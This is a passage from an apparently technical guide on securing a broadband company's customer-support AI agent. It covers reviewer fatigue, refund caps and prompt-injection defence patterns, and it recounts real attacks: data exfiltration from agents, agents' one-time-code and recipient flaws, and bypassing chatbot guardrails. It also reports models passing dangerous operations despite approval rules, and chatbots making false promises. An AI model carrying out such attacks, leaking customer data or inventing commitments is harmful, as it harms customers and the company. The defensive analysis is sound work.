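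Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a more reassuring finding from Anthropic, that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works when someone is watching a long task, but a refund takes seconds, which leaves no time to step in.

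The broadband company receives 1,000 tickets a day, and 12% of them need an action, which makes 120 proposals. At two minutes each, they take four hours to review. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer should approve 49 of every 50. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were bad, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, so both studies probably overstate how alert a real reviewer would be after weeks of correctly approving nearly everything.

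Turan simulated the effect of fatigue by assuming that a reviewer's reliability, *r*, falls with the number of reviews already done, ℓ:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 50, the reviewer catches every bad action in the first 50 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until the 90th, and stays at 20% from there. Someone who reviewed all 120 refunds would do the last 30 at that rate. In the simulation, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to this reviewer, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of all actions.

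Turan says that the result follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The result is still a good reason to divide the queue. If four people review thirty proposals each, they spend the same four hours in total, and each stays well below the assumed capacity.

A company can also measure its own reviewers by adding a few false proposals to the queue, with execution switched off, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Turan limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer, and recommends that where the truth eventually emerges, the person and the machine be compared against it and the better one used. Most refunds can be checked this way, because the ledger can settle whether a charge was a duplicate.

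### Paying small refunds automatically

For a duplicate charge, a fixed rule can compare the two ledger entries much as a reviewer would. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and using it leaves reviewers free for larger or more unusual cases.

There is also an argument from cost. Suppose a review costs £1.50, which is two minutes at £45 an hour, and 2% of proposals are wrong. Reviewing a refund of *A* pounds then saves 0.02 × *A* on average, so review pays for itself when

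0.02 × *A* > £1.50, which means *A* > £75.

This assumes that reviewers catch every wrong proposal. If they catch only a fraction *c*, the threshold becomes £1.50 / (0.02 × *c*). Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 75.8% on the best screen, a rate that would raise the threshold to about £99. Wrongful refusals raise it further because customers who are owed money write in again.

The calculation works best for actions that the company can undo. A £38 credit on her next bill is easy to reverse. Money paid back to a card is much harder to recover, so a cautious company might apply small credits automatically and set a lower maximum for automatic card refunds.

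### Attackers who stay below the limit

The £75 threshold assumes that a fixed 2% of proposals are wrong, but an attacker can raise that share by repeatedly requesting £74 refunds he isn't owed. If a share *p* of proposals is wrong, review saves money on refunds above £1.50 / *p*. For this attacker *p* is 1, so reviewing each of his £74 requests would save money. Approving fifty of them without review costs the company £3,700 and saves £75 in reviewers' time.

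The rule for duplicate charges resists this attack fairly well, because the ledger must show two payments, so the attacker would have to pay twice first. Goodwill credits are much more exposed. If the company credits anyone who says their connection dropped, the only evidence is the customer's word. An automatic rule should depend on something the company's systems recorded, such as the drops on her line.

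Two caps limit the damage when a rule turns out to be weak. Suppose the company allows each customer at most £75 of automatic refunds in 30 days, and all customers together at most £4,000 a day. An attacker with *k* accounts can then take, over *t* days within that period, no more than

min(£75 × *k*, £4,000 × *t*).

The per-customer cap limits an attacker with 50 stolen accounts to £3,750. Without the daily cap, an attacker with 500 accounts could take £37,000 in a day at £74 each. The daily cap limits him to £4,000. The total loss depends on how soon somebody notices, so reaching the daily cap should raise an alarm.

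The executor has to reserve the amount against both caps before it pays. If it only reads the totals first, two simultaneous refunds can both pass the check when only one fits under the caps. For this reason, Millstone and colleagues require decisions based on past events to go through one at a time. Their released prototype includes cumulative limits only as a design, so their trials don't show how well caps work in practice.

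Once the company reaches the daily cap, further proposals should go to the human queue, because honest customers are still owed their refunds. An attacker could exploit this by using up the cap with small requests and hiding a large one among the rest. In Turan's simulation of this kind of flooding, where the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action succeeded 40% of the time when accompanied by fifty filler actions. Large refunds therefore need their own queue.

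Random checks help catch patient attackers who stay below every limit. If staff review a random 5% of automatic refunds the next day, whatever their size, the chance that fifty false refunds all escape review is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 90 automatic refunds a day, the reviews take about nine minutes.

### A person, a rule or the agent

The three main positions can be compared on the same day's work. Suppose all 120 proposals are refunds. Ninety are within the £75 limit and average £30, and the other 30 are larger and average £200. Assume again that 2% are wrong and, generously, that reviewers catch every mistake.

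| Who decides | Reviews | Cost of review | Loss from ordinary errors | Total | Most an attacker can take without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, every time | 120 | £180 | £0 | £180 | Nothing |
| A rule up to £75, a person above | 30 | £45 | £54 | £99 | £4,000 a day |
| The agent, every time | 0 | £0 | £174 | £174 | Whatever the refund credential allows |

Having a person approve every action costs slightly more than broad autonomy on an ordinary day, so the reason to do it is to guard against attacks, and against mistakes whose harm can't be measured in money. It is the right choice for a new agent, because the £75 limit depends on an error rate that the company can't know until people have checked many proposals. If staff find 20 mistakes in the first 1,000 proposals, which takes a little over eight days, the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%, and the break-even point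 between £50 and £150.

Giving the agent the final say would turn it back into a confused deputy. Supporters of broad autonomy can cite Yan's study as evidence that people are often the weaker reviewers. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, and the people then approved nearly half. But the model made one decision on each of 18 harmless scripted actions, and nobody was trying to deceive it. In Jing's study, three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, let through 78.1% of dangerous operations despite an instruction to seek approval. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone could answer itself.

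Fixed rules for small, reversible actions are the best of the three options once the company knows its error rate, provided the caps are in place and the evidence comes from the company's own records. On this ticket, a rule can approve the £38 refund. A person should decide any request for compensation for the week of dropped calls, and an engineer should approve any change to the equipment in the customer's street.

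## Separating the reading of customers' text from the choice of actions

A broadband customer receives an email demanding payment for a new router, pastes it into a support ticket and asks whether it is genuine. If the email contains an instruction to the company's model, the triage agent might file her question as a general enquiry with the lowest priority, and the fraud team would never see it. The gateway would allow this because a triage agent has to be able to set any label and any priority. A gateway limits which calls an agent can make, but text in a ticket can still influence which of those calls the agent chooses.

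Developers train models to resist prompt injection, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, and anyone can send a support desk a hundred messages. The model that reads customers' messages should therefore not choose the actions.

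### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to limit what untrusted text can do once a model has read it.

| Pattern | What enters the model that reads untrusted text | What that model may output | What the text cannot influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The request, but never the result of an action | A choice from a fixed list, sometimes with blanks filled in | Anything outside the list |
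| Plan-then-execute | Tool results, after the plan is fixed | The contents of the planned calls | Which calls run, and in what order |
| Map-reduce | One document at a time | A yes or no, a number or another restricted value | How the system reads the other documents |
| Dual model | Text passed on by a model that has tools | Restricted values, or text stored under a name | The model with tools, except through the restricted values |
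| Code-then-execute | Text passed on by a program written beforehand | Values for the program to use | The program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The request, which the system then deletes | A query | The later answer, except through the query |

The action selector suits classification and routing, which are choices from lists. For example, the model picks "line fault" when a customer reports that a connection keeps dropping. Customers can trigger anything on the list by asking for it, so every entry has to be safe for anyone to use. The model never receives the result of its choice, so it cannot look up two £38 charges and then decide whether to propose a refund.

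Plan-then-execute protects against hostile tool results but not against a hostile request. In the paper's example, an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and writing one email. A hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email but cannot add another tool call. On a support desk, the request is the untrusted text, so a model that plans from the customer's message lets the customer determine the plan. The company would have to set the plan before anyone opens a ticket.

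Map-reduce is useful when many people write about the same problem. During a suspected outage, a separate model call can read each message and answer yes or no as to whether it reports a lost connection, and ordinary code can count the answers by street. A hostile message can falsify only its own answer, which its author could also do by lying about the connection. The code should count accounts instead of messages, so that one person cannot fake an outage by sending many messages.

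Willison's 2023 dual-model pattern is the closest to what triage needs. A quarantined model without tools reads the message, and a privileged model with tools works from the quarantined model's restricted answers. The privileged model can also refer to longer text by name without reading it. For example, it could attach "note 1" to an engineer's ticket, and an ordinary program would insert the customer's description of the fault.

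In the code-then-execute pattern, a model writes a short program for each request, and the program calls the tools and passes untrusted text to models that have no tools. This works well for an assistant whose users ask for something different every time. But triage follows much the same steps on every ticket, so an engineer can write the program once and test it.

Context minimisation protects later steps from the customer's text. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query and deletes the message before the model writes an answer. Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, but thought it would work if the returned data could not include any of the original text. At the broadband company, the model that drafts the reply can work from a few extracted fields and the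 billing facts.

### The paper's customer-service case

The paper applies the patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. It treats the retailer's own documents as low-risk and uses authentication to keep customers away from each other's orders. The main remaining danger is hostile text in a customer's message, which she may have pasted without understanding it. That text could make the chatbot leak her data or say something embarrassing that ends up in a screenshot.

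The paper describes three designs. In the first, a separate classifier refuses any message that isn't about furniture. It judges the message as a whole, so an attacker can combine a furniture question with something else. The second compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the one it most resembles. This blocks legitimate requests missing from the list, and an attacker can word a message so that it resembles the wrong entry, although every entry should be safe to run. The third is context minimisation, but the paper doesn't assess its security or usefulness.

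They call keeping the chatbot on topic the largest problem in this application. In triage, messages that are on topic but misleading, such as a false claim of a double charge, cause more serious failures, and a topic check does not catch them.

### The claim about eight of the ten cases

Hirschberg (2026) says that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection* concedes in eight of its ten case studies that something gets through even the most constrained design. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents, so he has a commercial interest in these remaining weaknesses.

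The count is Hirschberg's own, and it is correct only for the most constrained design that the paper assesses. For the furniture chatbot and a booking assistant, the paper suggests further designs without assessing them, so it shows a weakness surviving its last design in six cases and leaves those two open. On the other hand, Hirschberg treats a software-engineering agent as an exception, although the paper says only that an attack is "unlikely" to survive its strict formatting, which limits function names to 30 characters. Willison doubted that even 30 characters of free text would be safe.

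The remaining weaknesses also vary in severity. A hostile CV can raise its own ranking, but, as the paper notes, so can a well-written one. The weakness in the email assistant is much worse, because hostile text could hide private data in an outgoing message.

Map-reduce and the dual model can restrict the values an action carries to numbers or fixed categories, so Hirschberg's further claim that none of the patterns constrains those values goes too far. He is more convincing when he says that the weakness disappears when the agent's output is limited to a fixed set of values, and that triage bots and routers can be limited in this way. His clearest example is a medical chatbot that reduces a patient's account to fields with no open text. The summary cannot carry an injected instruction, but the patient can still report false symptoms.

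### A combined design for the broadband ticket

The company can combine several of these patterns for the customer with the double charge and the dropped connection. An isolated model reads her message and fills in a form. It has no tools, no connection to the gateway and no memory of other tickets.

| Field | What the model may return | On this ticket | What ordinary code does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
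| Problem | One or two of twelve categories | Duplicate charge, dropped connection | Rejects anything not on the list |
| Invoice number | Up to ten digits, or none | None | Checks that the invoice is hers |
| Urgency | Normal or urgent | Normal | Uses it to raise the priority, never to lower it |
| Safety | Whether she says she relies on the line for safety | No | Sends a "yes" to a member of staff |

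Many model suppliers can force a model's output into such a format, but the code should still check every field. The code then queries the gateway for the facts that the categories require. The customer gave no invoice number, so the code requests this month's invoices and the record of her line.

A rule table chooses the proposals. If the category is "duplicate charge" and the ledger shows two payments for the same line and month, the table proposes a refund of the second. Otherwise the ticket goes to the billing queue. Comparing line numbers prevents the mistake described earlier, where a charge for the customer's mother's house was treated as a duplicate. If the category is "dropped connection" and the customer's line has dropped more than five times this week, the table proposes a ticket for network support.

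A second model could replace the rule table if there were too many combinations to write down. It would have to work from the fields and facts without seeing the message, earlier correspondence or notes that quote a customer. For refunds, a table is easier to test.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of handover in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their isolated model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. They keep lists of values short so that an attacker cannot spell out a message one item at a time. None of their test attacks succeeded against the separated agents, while between 31.7% and 98.9% succeeded against the ordinary ones.

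The effect of the separation depended on the task. A shopping agent that received two scores for each product review completed 22.4% of its tasks, compared with 21.8% without the separation. A calendar agent that received a list of time slots instead of emails completed 91%, compared with 90%. But the completion rate of an agent that fixed software bugs fell from 68.3% to 45.0% when it received a category and some line numbers instead of the written bug report. The paper attributes this drop to the importance of natural-language context in these tasks.

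Sorting a billing complaint resembles the calendar task, so the separation should do little harm there. Diagnosing a line fault is more like fixing a bug, because the customer may mention something the form has no field for, such as that her connection fails whenever it rains. The code should therefore attach her own description to the engineer's ticket for a person to read, and keep it out of the rule table's input.

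### What hostile text can still do

Jacob and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prevent deception. An attacker can still use an injected instruction or an ordinary lie to make the isolated model fill in the form wrongly. On a support desk, the most likely results are false urgency, a wrong category and misleading text passed to staff.

An attacker can fake urgency, because anyone can claim to rely on their line for a medical alarm. If one employee takes two minutes to check each claim and an attacker submits a false one from each of 200 stolen accounts, the next genuine claim waits 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. A limit of one open claim per account stops a single customer from flooding the queue, but it doesn't stop this attack. The company can check customers on its register of safety-dependent lines first, which cuts their wait to a few minutes. Customers who never registered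 would still wait behind the false claims, so a sudden surge should also bring in more staff.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because hostile text could also make an emergency look routine. To prevent that, the code sets

priority = max(priority from the message, minimum from the register and the safety box on the contact form).

A customer's text can then raise a ticket's priority but never lower it below the minimum. This doesn't help the customer who pasted the fraudulent email, because no record shows that her question is urgent. A separate box for pasted material would let the isolated model classify her own words without reading the email. Some customers will use the wrong box, so staff should also read a random sample of low-priority tickets.

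A customer who wants a goodwill payment might falsely report a duplicate charge, and the ticket could then get the wrong category. But the category only determines which records the code consults. If the ledger shows only one payment, the rule table proposes no refund and sends the ticket to billing. A false category can also send a ticket to a less careful team. Someone trying to take over an account might have the request filed as a change of address, so the receiving team must do its own identity check regardless of the category.

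**Misleading text for staff.** Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions do not stop text from deceiving the person who reads it. The danger is greatest if the isolated model writes a summary, because a customer's claim that "billing has agreed to this" could then appear as the company's own finding. The company should instead build the summary from the form with a fixed template, and show the message separately as the customer's words, in plain text with invisible characters removed. It should also keep the message away from any more powerful agent. Staff may still believe a plausible lie, as they might have before the company used a model.

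### Testing the remedies

Because the form has few possible values, a company can test almost everything a hostile message could do to the choice of proposal. Twelve categories, taken one or two at a time, give 78 possibilities. The invoice number can be missing, the customer's own or someone else's, and the urgency and safety fields have two values each. That makes

78 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 936 combinations.

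A test program submits each combination for a fictitious customer and checks that every proposal concerns her account, that no refund appears without two payments for the same line and month, and that the priority never falls below the minimum. Testing every combination with three versions of her ledger (a duplicate charge, no duplicate, and a duplicate already refunded) takes 2,808 runs, which finish quickly because they don't involve a model.

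This test assumes the attacker has full control of the form, so nobody needs to invent attack messages. Willison also recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model controls all of its output. The test would no longer be possible if the form had an open text field that the rule table or a second model could read.

To measure how often the isolated model makes mistakes, which the test does not do, the company needs real tickets with known answers. It can also submit pairs of tickets that describe the same problem, one calmly and one with an unsupported claim of urgency, and count how often the result changes. The studies discussed here covered shopping, calendars, software, banking and office work, so their error rates may not apply to a support desk.

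The company can test its support staff the way it tests refund reviewers, with fictitious tickets that contain false claims.

### Tracking where values came from

A fixed form cannot handle a request nobody anticipated. Other methods let a model plan more freely, but they record the origin of each value and check it before sending a call.

The best-known system is CaMeL (2025), the paper's example of code-then-execute. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), its privileged model writes a plan from the trusted request, and its quarantined model reads everything else. A special interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before every tool call. If a hostile document supplies a new recipient for a private file, the interpreter blocks the transfer. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025),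 labels data for trust and secrecy and carries the labels forward as the agent works.

On the broadband ticket, an invoice number would be trusted if it came from the billing system but not if it came from the customer's message. The refund operation could then require a trusted invoice number and amount. The combined design does this more simply because its code always takes both from the ledger.

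These systems usually trust the user's request. A support desk cannot trust a customer's request, but that request must still be able to lead to a refund. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, which risks the fatigue described earlier. For duplicate charges, a check against the ledger can replace that approval.

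Labels can also miss some kinds of influence. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could learn private information by triggering errors in the program. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) try to trace influence through paraphrases, decisions and an agent's memory. Their system detected more of this influence than FIDES did in a benchmark of 400 scenarios. It works offline, so it could help a company investigate a wrongful refund but couldn't stop one.

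Narisetty and colleagues, citing its developers' results, report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text for which model suppliers charge. The tasks came from the AgentDojo benchmark, whose first version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases fixed in advance. A real attacker can adapt to the defence, so the security results may be too optimistic. FIDES's developers report a "modest loss in utility".

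CaMeL also requires some preparation. Its planner writes its program before it receives any tool's output, so it needs output descriptions, which few tools provide, as noted earlier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls adding them a modest, one-time job.

Checking tool calls without tracking values can reduce task completion more and require more model calls. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies rules to each tool call and its arguments, with a small open model. Successful attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Completion of banking tasks was unaffected, while completion of workplace messaging tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The test used only eight user tasks from each area, and the researchers describe it as preliminary.

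Filtering out hostile messages doesn't necessarily let an agent complete more tasks than separating reading from action does. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), adding a detector to GPT-4o, an older model, reduced the share of tasks it completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%. Some of the benchmark's attacks overwrite information that the task requires, so even a perfect defence could not reach 100%.

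For triage, the fixed form is the better starting point. If 8% of the company's 1,000 daily tickets fit no category, staff must sort 80 by hand, which takes two hours and forty minutes at two minutes each. The company can reduce that time by adding categories for recurring requests. Value tracking is worth considering only if many of the remaining tickets need a different sequence of lookups each time.

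## Sending replies to customers

The executor has paid the £38 and network support has the fault ticket, but nobody has told the customer. Letting the agent reply to her unsupervised is risky, even though a reply changes nothing in the billing system. It can disclose data, carry harmful content under the company's name, or make a promise the company has to keep, and the company cannot take it back once she has read it.

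The agent should therefore propose a message the same way it proposes a refund. It supplies some text and chooses a template. The gateway determines who receives the message and what it may contain, then sends it or queues it for staff.

### The path of a reply

| Part of the message | Who supplies it | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The gateway | Takes the address from the verified account on the ticket and copies in nobody else |
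| Template | The agent, from a list | Checks that the company's records support it |
| Amounts, dates and statuses | The gateway | Fills them in from the live ledger and the record of her line |
| Free text | The agent | Limits the length, removes markup and looks for other customers' data |
| Links | The template | Allows only complete addresses that staff have approved |

On this ticket, the agent picks the templates "duplicate charge refunded" and "fault passed to network support", and adds a sentence of apology. The gateway accepts the refund template only because the payment system has returned a receipt. The finished reply reads:

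> We're sorry that your connection has been so unreliable. We charged you £38 twice this month, and on 6 October we refunded £38 to the card you paid with. Your bank may take several days to show it. Your line dropped 14 times this week, and network support is looking into the cause.

The gateway holds any free text that mentions a date or a sum of money. If the agent had added that an engineer would visit on Friday, the draft would have gone to a member of staff, who could have seen that nobody had booked a visit.

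The gateway checks each reply for other customers' data by finding everything that has the form of an account number, invoice number, email address, phone number or postcode and comparing it with this customer's records. If anything doesn't match, the gateway holds the reply. This will sometimes delay a harmless reply, such as one that repeats a new phone number the customer has just given. The check will also miss another customer's name or a number written out in words, so it is only a backup to limiting what the agent can read.

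If the customer opened the ticket while logged in, the company can post the full reply in her account and email her only a notice that it is there. Having to log in to read the reply will irritate some people, but a notice sent to the wrong address discloses very little.

### Markup, links and chat history

Both the wording and the formatting of a reply can do harm. If a chat window renders whatever the model outputs, a stranger's text can run as code in someone's browser. Lenovo's support chatbot had this kind of flaw. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that researchers could use the flaw to steal session cookies, which keep a person logged in, and perhaps to reach corporate systems. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

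The security company Pen Test Partners found a milder case in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists four weaknesses. A user could get around the chatbot's guardrails, extract internal information through prompt injection, and insert web-page code that ran in the user's own chat window. The server also did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers. Nor did it consistently enforce the controls that Eurostar had put in the interface. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the server properly validated only the latest message, so a user could alter earlier ones.

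Little harm seems to have been possible at the time. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports Eurostar's statement that this data was never at risk. Pen Test Partners was more worried about a later version that might handle bookings or accounts. A triage agent already deals with accounts, so its gateway should send plain text and keep its own copy of the conversation rather than accept the history the customer's browser supplies.

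Links need similar care. In September 2025, The Hacker News reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, that let an agent send details of sales leads to an outside address in an image request. The attack relied on an expired domain. Salesforce has since secured that domain again and now blocks output to addresses it doesn't trust. Somebody has to keep such a list up to date, because an approved domain can change owners. Even a trusted site can receive private data if the agent writes part of the link, so the gateway inserts complete addresses from the template.

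### Recipients, identity and one-time codes

Many support desks take requests by email, and an email contains several addresses that a careless program can confuse. At the DEF CON security conference in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding software flaws, presented his research on customer-service agents. It earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe the failures, which come down to a few missing checks:

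| Subject | Missing check | Consequence | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whether every address on the reply belonged to the account holder | An outsider received a customer's data | Ignore the addresses in the incoming email |
| Identity | Whether the sender the mail system had verified was the customer whose account the agent opened | An outsider could act as that customer | Identify customers only by login |
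| Identity | Whether the customer had meant to make the request | An automatic reply from her mailbox counted as an instruction | Take no instructions about an account from email |
| One-time codes | Whether the limit on wrong guesses followed the account | An outsider got extra guesses | Count failures per account, across email, chat and phone |
| One-time codes | Whether a code in the support inbox was meant for the agent | An outsider could obtain a code for one of the company's own accounts | Keep automated mail away from the agent |

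Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many agents passed these tests, so their article can't establish how common the failures are. It does show that a successful email authentication check is not enough to give access to an account, because the agent may then use a different address from the one that passed. The company's login service should handle one-time codes, and the agent needs to know only whether the customer has logged in. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* sets a similar minimum, allowing only verified users to reach actions that return non-public data or change records.

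Some of the agents also let outsiders send messages in the company's name. Support software often emails customers a transcript of their chat. In one case, an outsider could make the company's support address send a phishing message to another customer by supplying both the recipient and the text. The gateway's replies should therefore not quote the customer's messages.

An address in the company's records can also be wrong. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of conference research by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes an attack in which a Salesforce assistant changed the email address on every customer contact, so that later messages would have gone to the attacker. The triage agent should not be able to propose an address change. When a customer changes her address, the company should notify the old one, and the gateway should withhold account details for a few days unless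 she logs in to read them.

### When the attacker is the right recipient

Sending replies only to the person on the ticket doesn't help if that person is trying to steal data. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 demonstration with a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The original worked much like a triage agent. According to Zenity, it read customers' emails, looked up their earlier dealings with the firm and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant.

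Zenity's replica could read a file of account owners and a Salesforce customer database. After one email from an outsider, it replied with the entire file, about ten rows. After another email, it sent dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in the message. No person approved either reply. Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the database was a test copy, so no real customers were exposed.

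Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix in April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it. Based on its own tests, Zenity believes the fix is mainly a filter for hostile instructions and expects other wordings to get through. Mitchell relays a warning that more than 3,500 public agents remain open to similar attacks, but *Pwn the Enterprise* says only that the team found this number of agents on the internet, not that anyone tested them all.

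McKinsey's agent needed to write only to colleagues, so a list of permitted recipients would have stopped both leaks. Zenity also recommends restricting who can trigger an agent by email. The broadband company can do neither, because its customers must be able to write in and get an answer. It relies on the customer-bound token, which prevents the agent from reading other customers' records. The gateway can also limit how much data a reply contains, for example by holding a reply about two charges that lists twenty invoice numbers. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that the security company Capsule found no limit on the amount of data an Agentforce agent could email out in a similar attack.

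### Promises the company has to keep

A reply can pass all of these checks and still be false. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada had no such policy, and the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

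Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to reduce the price. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the correct price was $979.48 and awarded Moffatt the difference of $650.88. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the correct rule was on its website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, but the result would have been the same whether a language model invented the policy or an employee typed it in.

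Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether clear terms could have protected it.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further and treated a chatbot's answers as the conduct of the business that used it. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The clinic argued that the software worked autonomously. In the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court found that the clinic had enough control over the software because it had later stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a keyword filter. Eckert (2026) notes in *Liability for AI* that accurate source material was no defence. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal.

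DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may now be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even if they were careful. That describes Hamm better than Moffatt, which was based on a lack of care. As of June 2026, the law firm knew of no similar American decision. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may not help companies much. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that another German court rejected that argument from Google in a case about its AI search summaries.

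Another court has ruled the other way. City News Service reports that a Chinese chatbot gave a user, Liang, false information and then offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance because the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding offer. But the false information seems to have concerned college admissions, while Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own fares. A support desk's replies are much closer to Air Canada's case.

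Companies sometimes keep a chatbot's false promise without a court order. In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car. When he asked for $28,000, it replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the chatbot had confused the balance of his loan with the price of the car. An employee withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after a broadcaster called. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) adds that only people may now make such offers at the dealership.

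None of these reports suggests that the chatbot changed anything in a live system. The broadband company could face the same problem. Suppose a reply tells the customer that, because of the faults, she may leave her contract early without a fee. She signs up with a competitor, and the billing system charges her £120 for leaving. The agent never made a billing request, so the gateway had nothing to refuse, but the company will probably have to give up the £120.

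Customers who push a chatbot into a promise have a weaker case than Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and had no reason to doubt the answer. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa relays a social media post about someone who reportedly spent an hour talking a small British company's chatbot into an 80% discount. The company cancelled the order.

### Who presses send

The company can send replies in one of three ways: staff send every draft, the system sends approved templates automatically and staff handle the rest, or the system sends free text automatically. To compare these, suppose the company writes 1,000 replies a day and 700 fit a template. Suppose also that 1% of free-text drafts contain a false promise and that reviewing a draft takes one minute.

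Reviewers will miss some of the false promises. The table uses the 24% miss rate from the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, but only as a placeholder, because checking a customer reply is a different task from judging a permission request.

| Setting | Review time a day | False promises drafted | False promises sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sends every draft | 16 hours 40 minutes | 10 | About 2 |
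| Templates go automatically, a person sends the rest | 5 hours | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Free text goes automatically | None | 10 | 10 |

The middle setting ranks best in the table because it uses less free text and leaves reviewers fewer drafts to approve by habit. It also answers most customers at night, when no reviewers are working. This ranking depends on the templates being correct and the gateway catching any that are badly chosen.

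Automatically sending free-text replies about accounts is hard to justify. A filter can hold drafts containing words such as "refund" or "guarantee", as the German clinic's filter did with the specialist title, but it would miss a promise such as "we'll take care of that for you". Claw Times reports that Salesforce now requires a person's confirmation by default when an agent acts by email.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the screen misleads the reviewer. In one of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples, a customer's email quoted an invented message from the support team, and the staff screen displayed it as a genuine approval of a $4,200 refund. In another, the company's search index included a public forum comment about a nonexistent discount code. The agent could then offer the code to customers, and staff saw a citation that looked like one to an internal document. A careful reviewer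 could therefore approve a false promise without anyone touching a live system.

To prevent this, the screen should take the ticket's history only from the company's own records, and the agent should take policies only from pages that staff maintain. The reviewer also needs to see the relevant policy beside any sentence that commits the company to something.

The company should test these reviewers with planted errors, as it does with its refund reviewers, and record how long each draft stays open. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word reply takes 25 seconds to read, so a reviewer who regularly sends replies of that length after five seconds is not reading them.

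A mistake in a template reaches every customer who receives it. Suppose the company ends a scheme that paid £5 for each day without service but forgets to withdraw the template that offers it. If 400 customers then lose their connection for two days and receive that reply, the company has promised them a total of £4,000. Each template therefore needs a named owner and an expiry date, after which the gateway stops sending it until the owner has rechecked it.

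## What the audit record must show

Suppose the finance team queries the £38 refund a month later and asks an investigator to explain it. She needs to know who asked for the money, which agent handled the ticket, what it had read, which rule decided the proposal, who approved it and what changed. The audit record has to show all of this without relying on the agent's own account.

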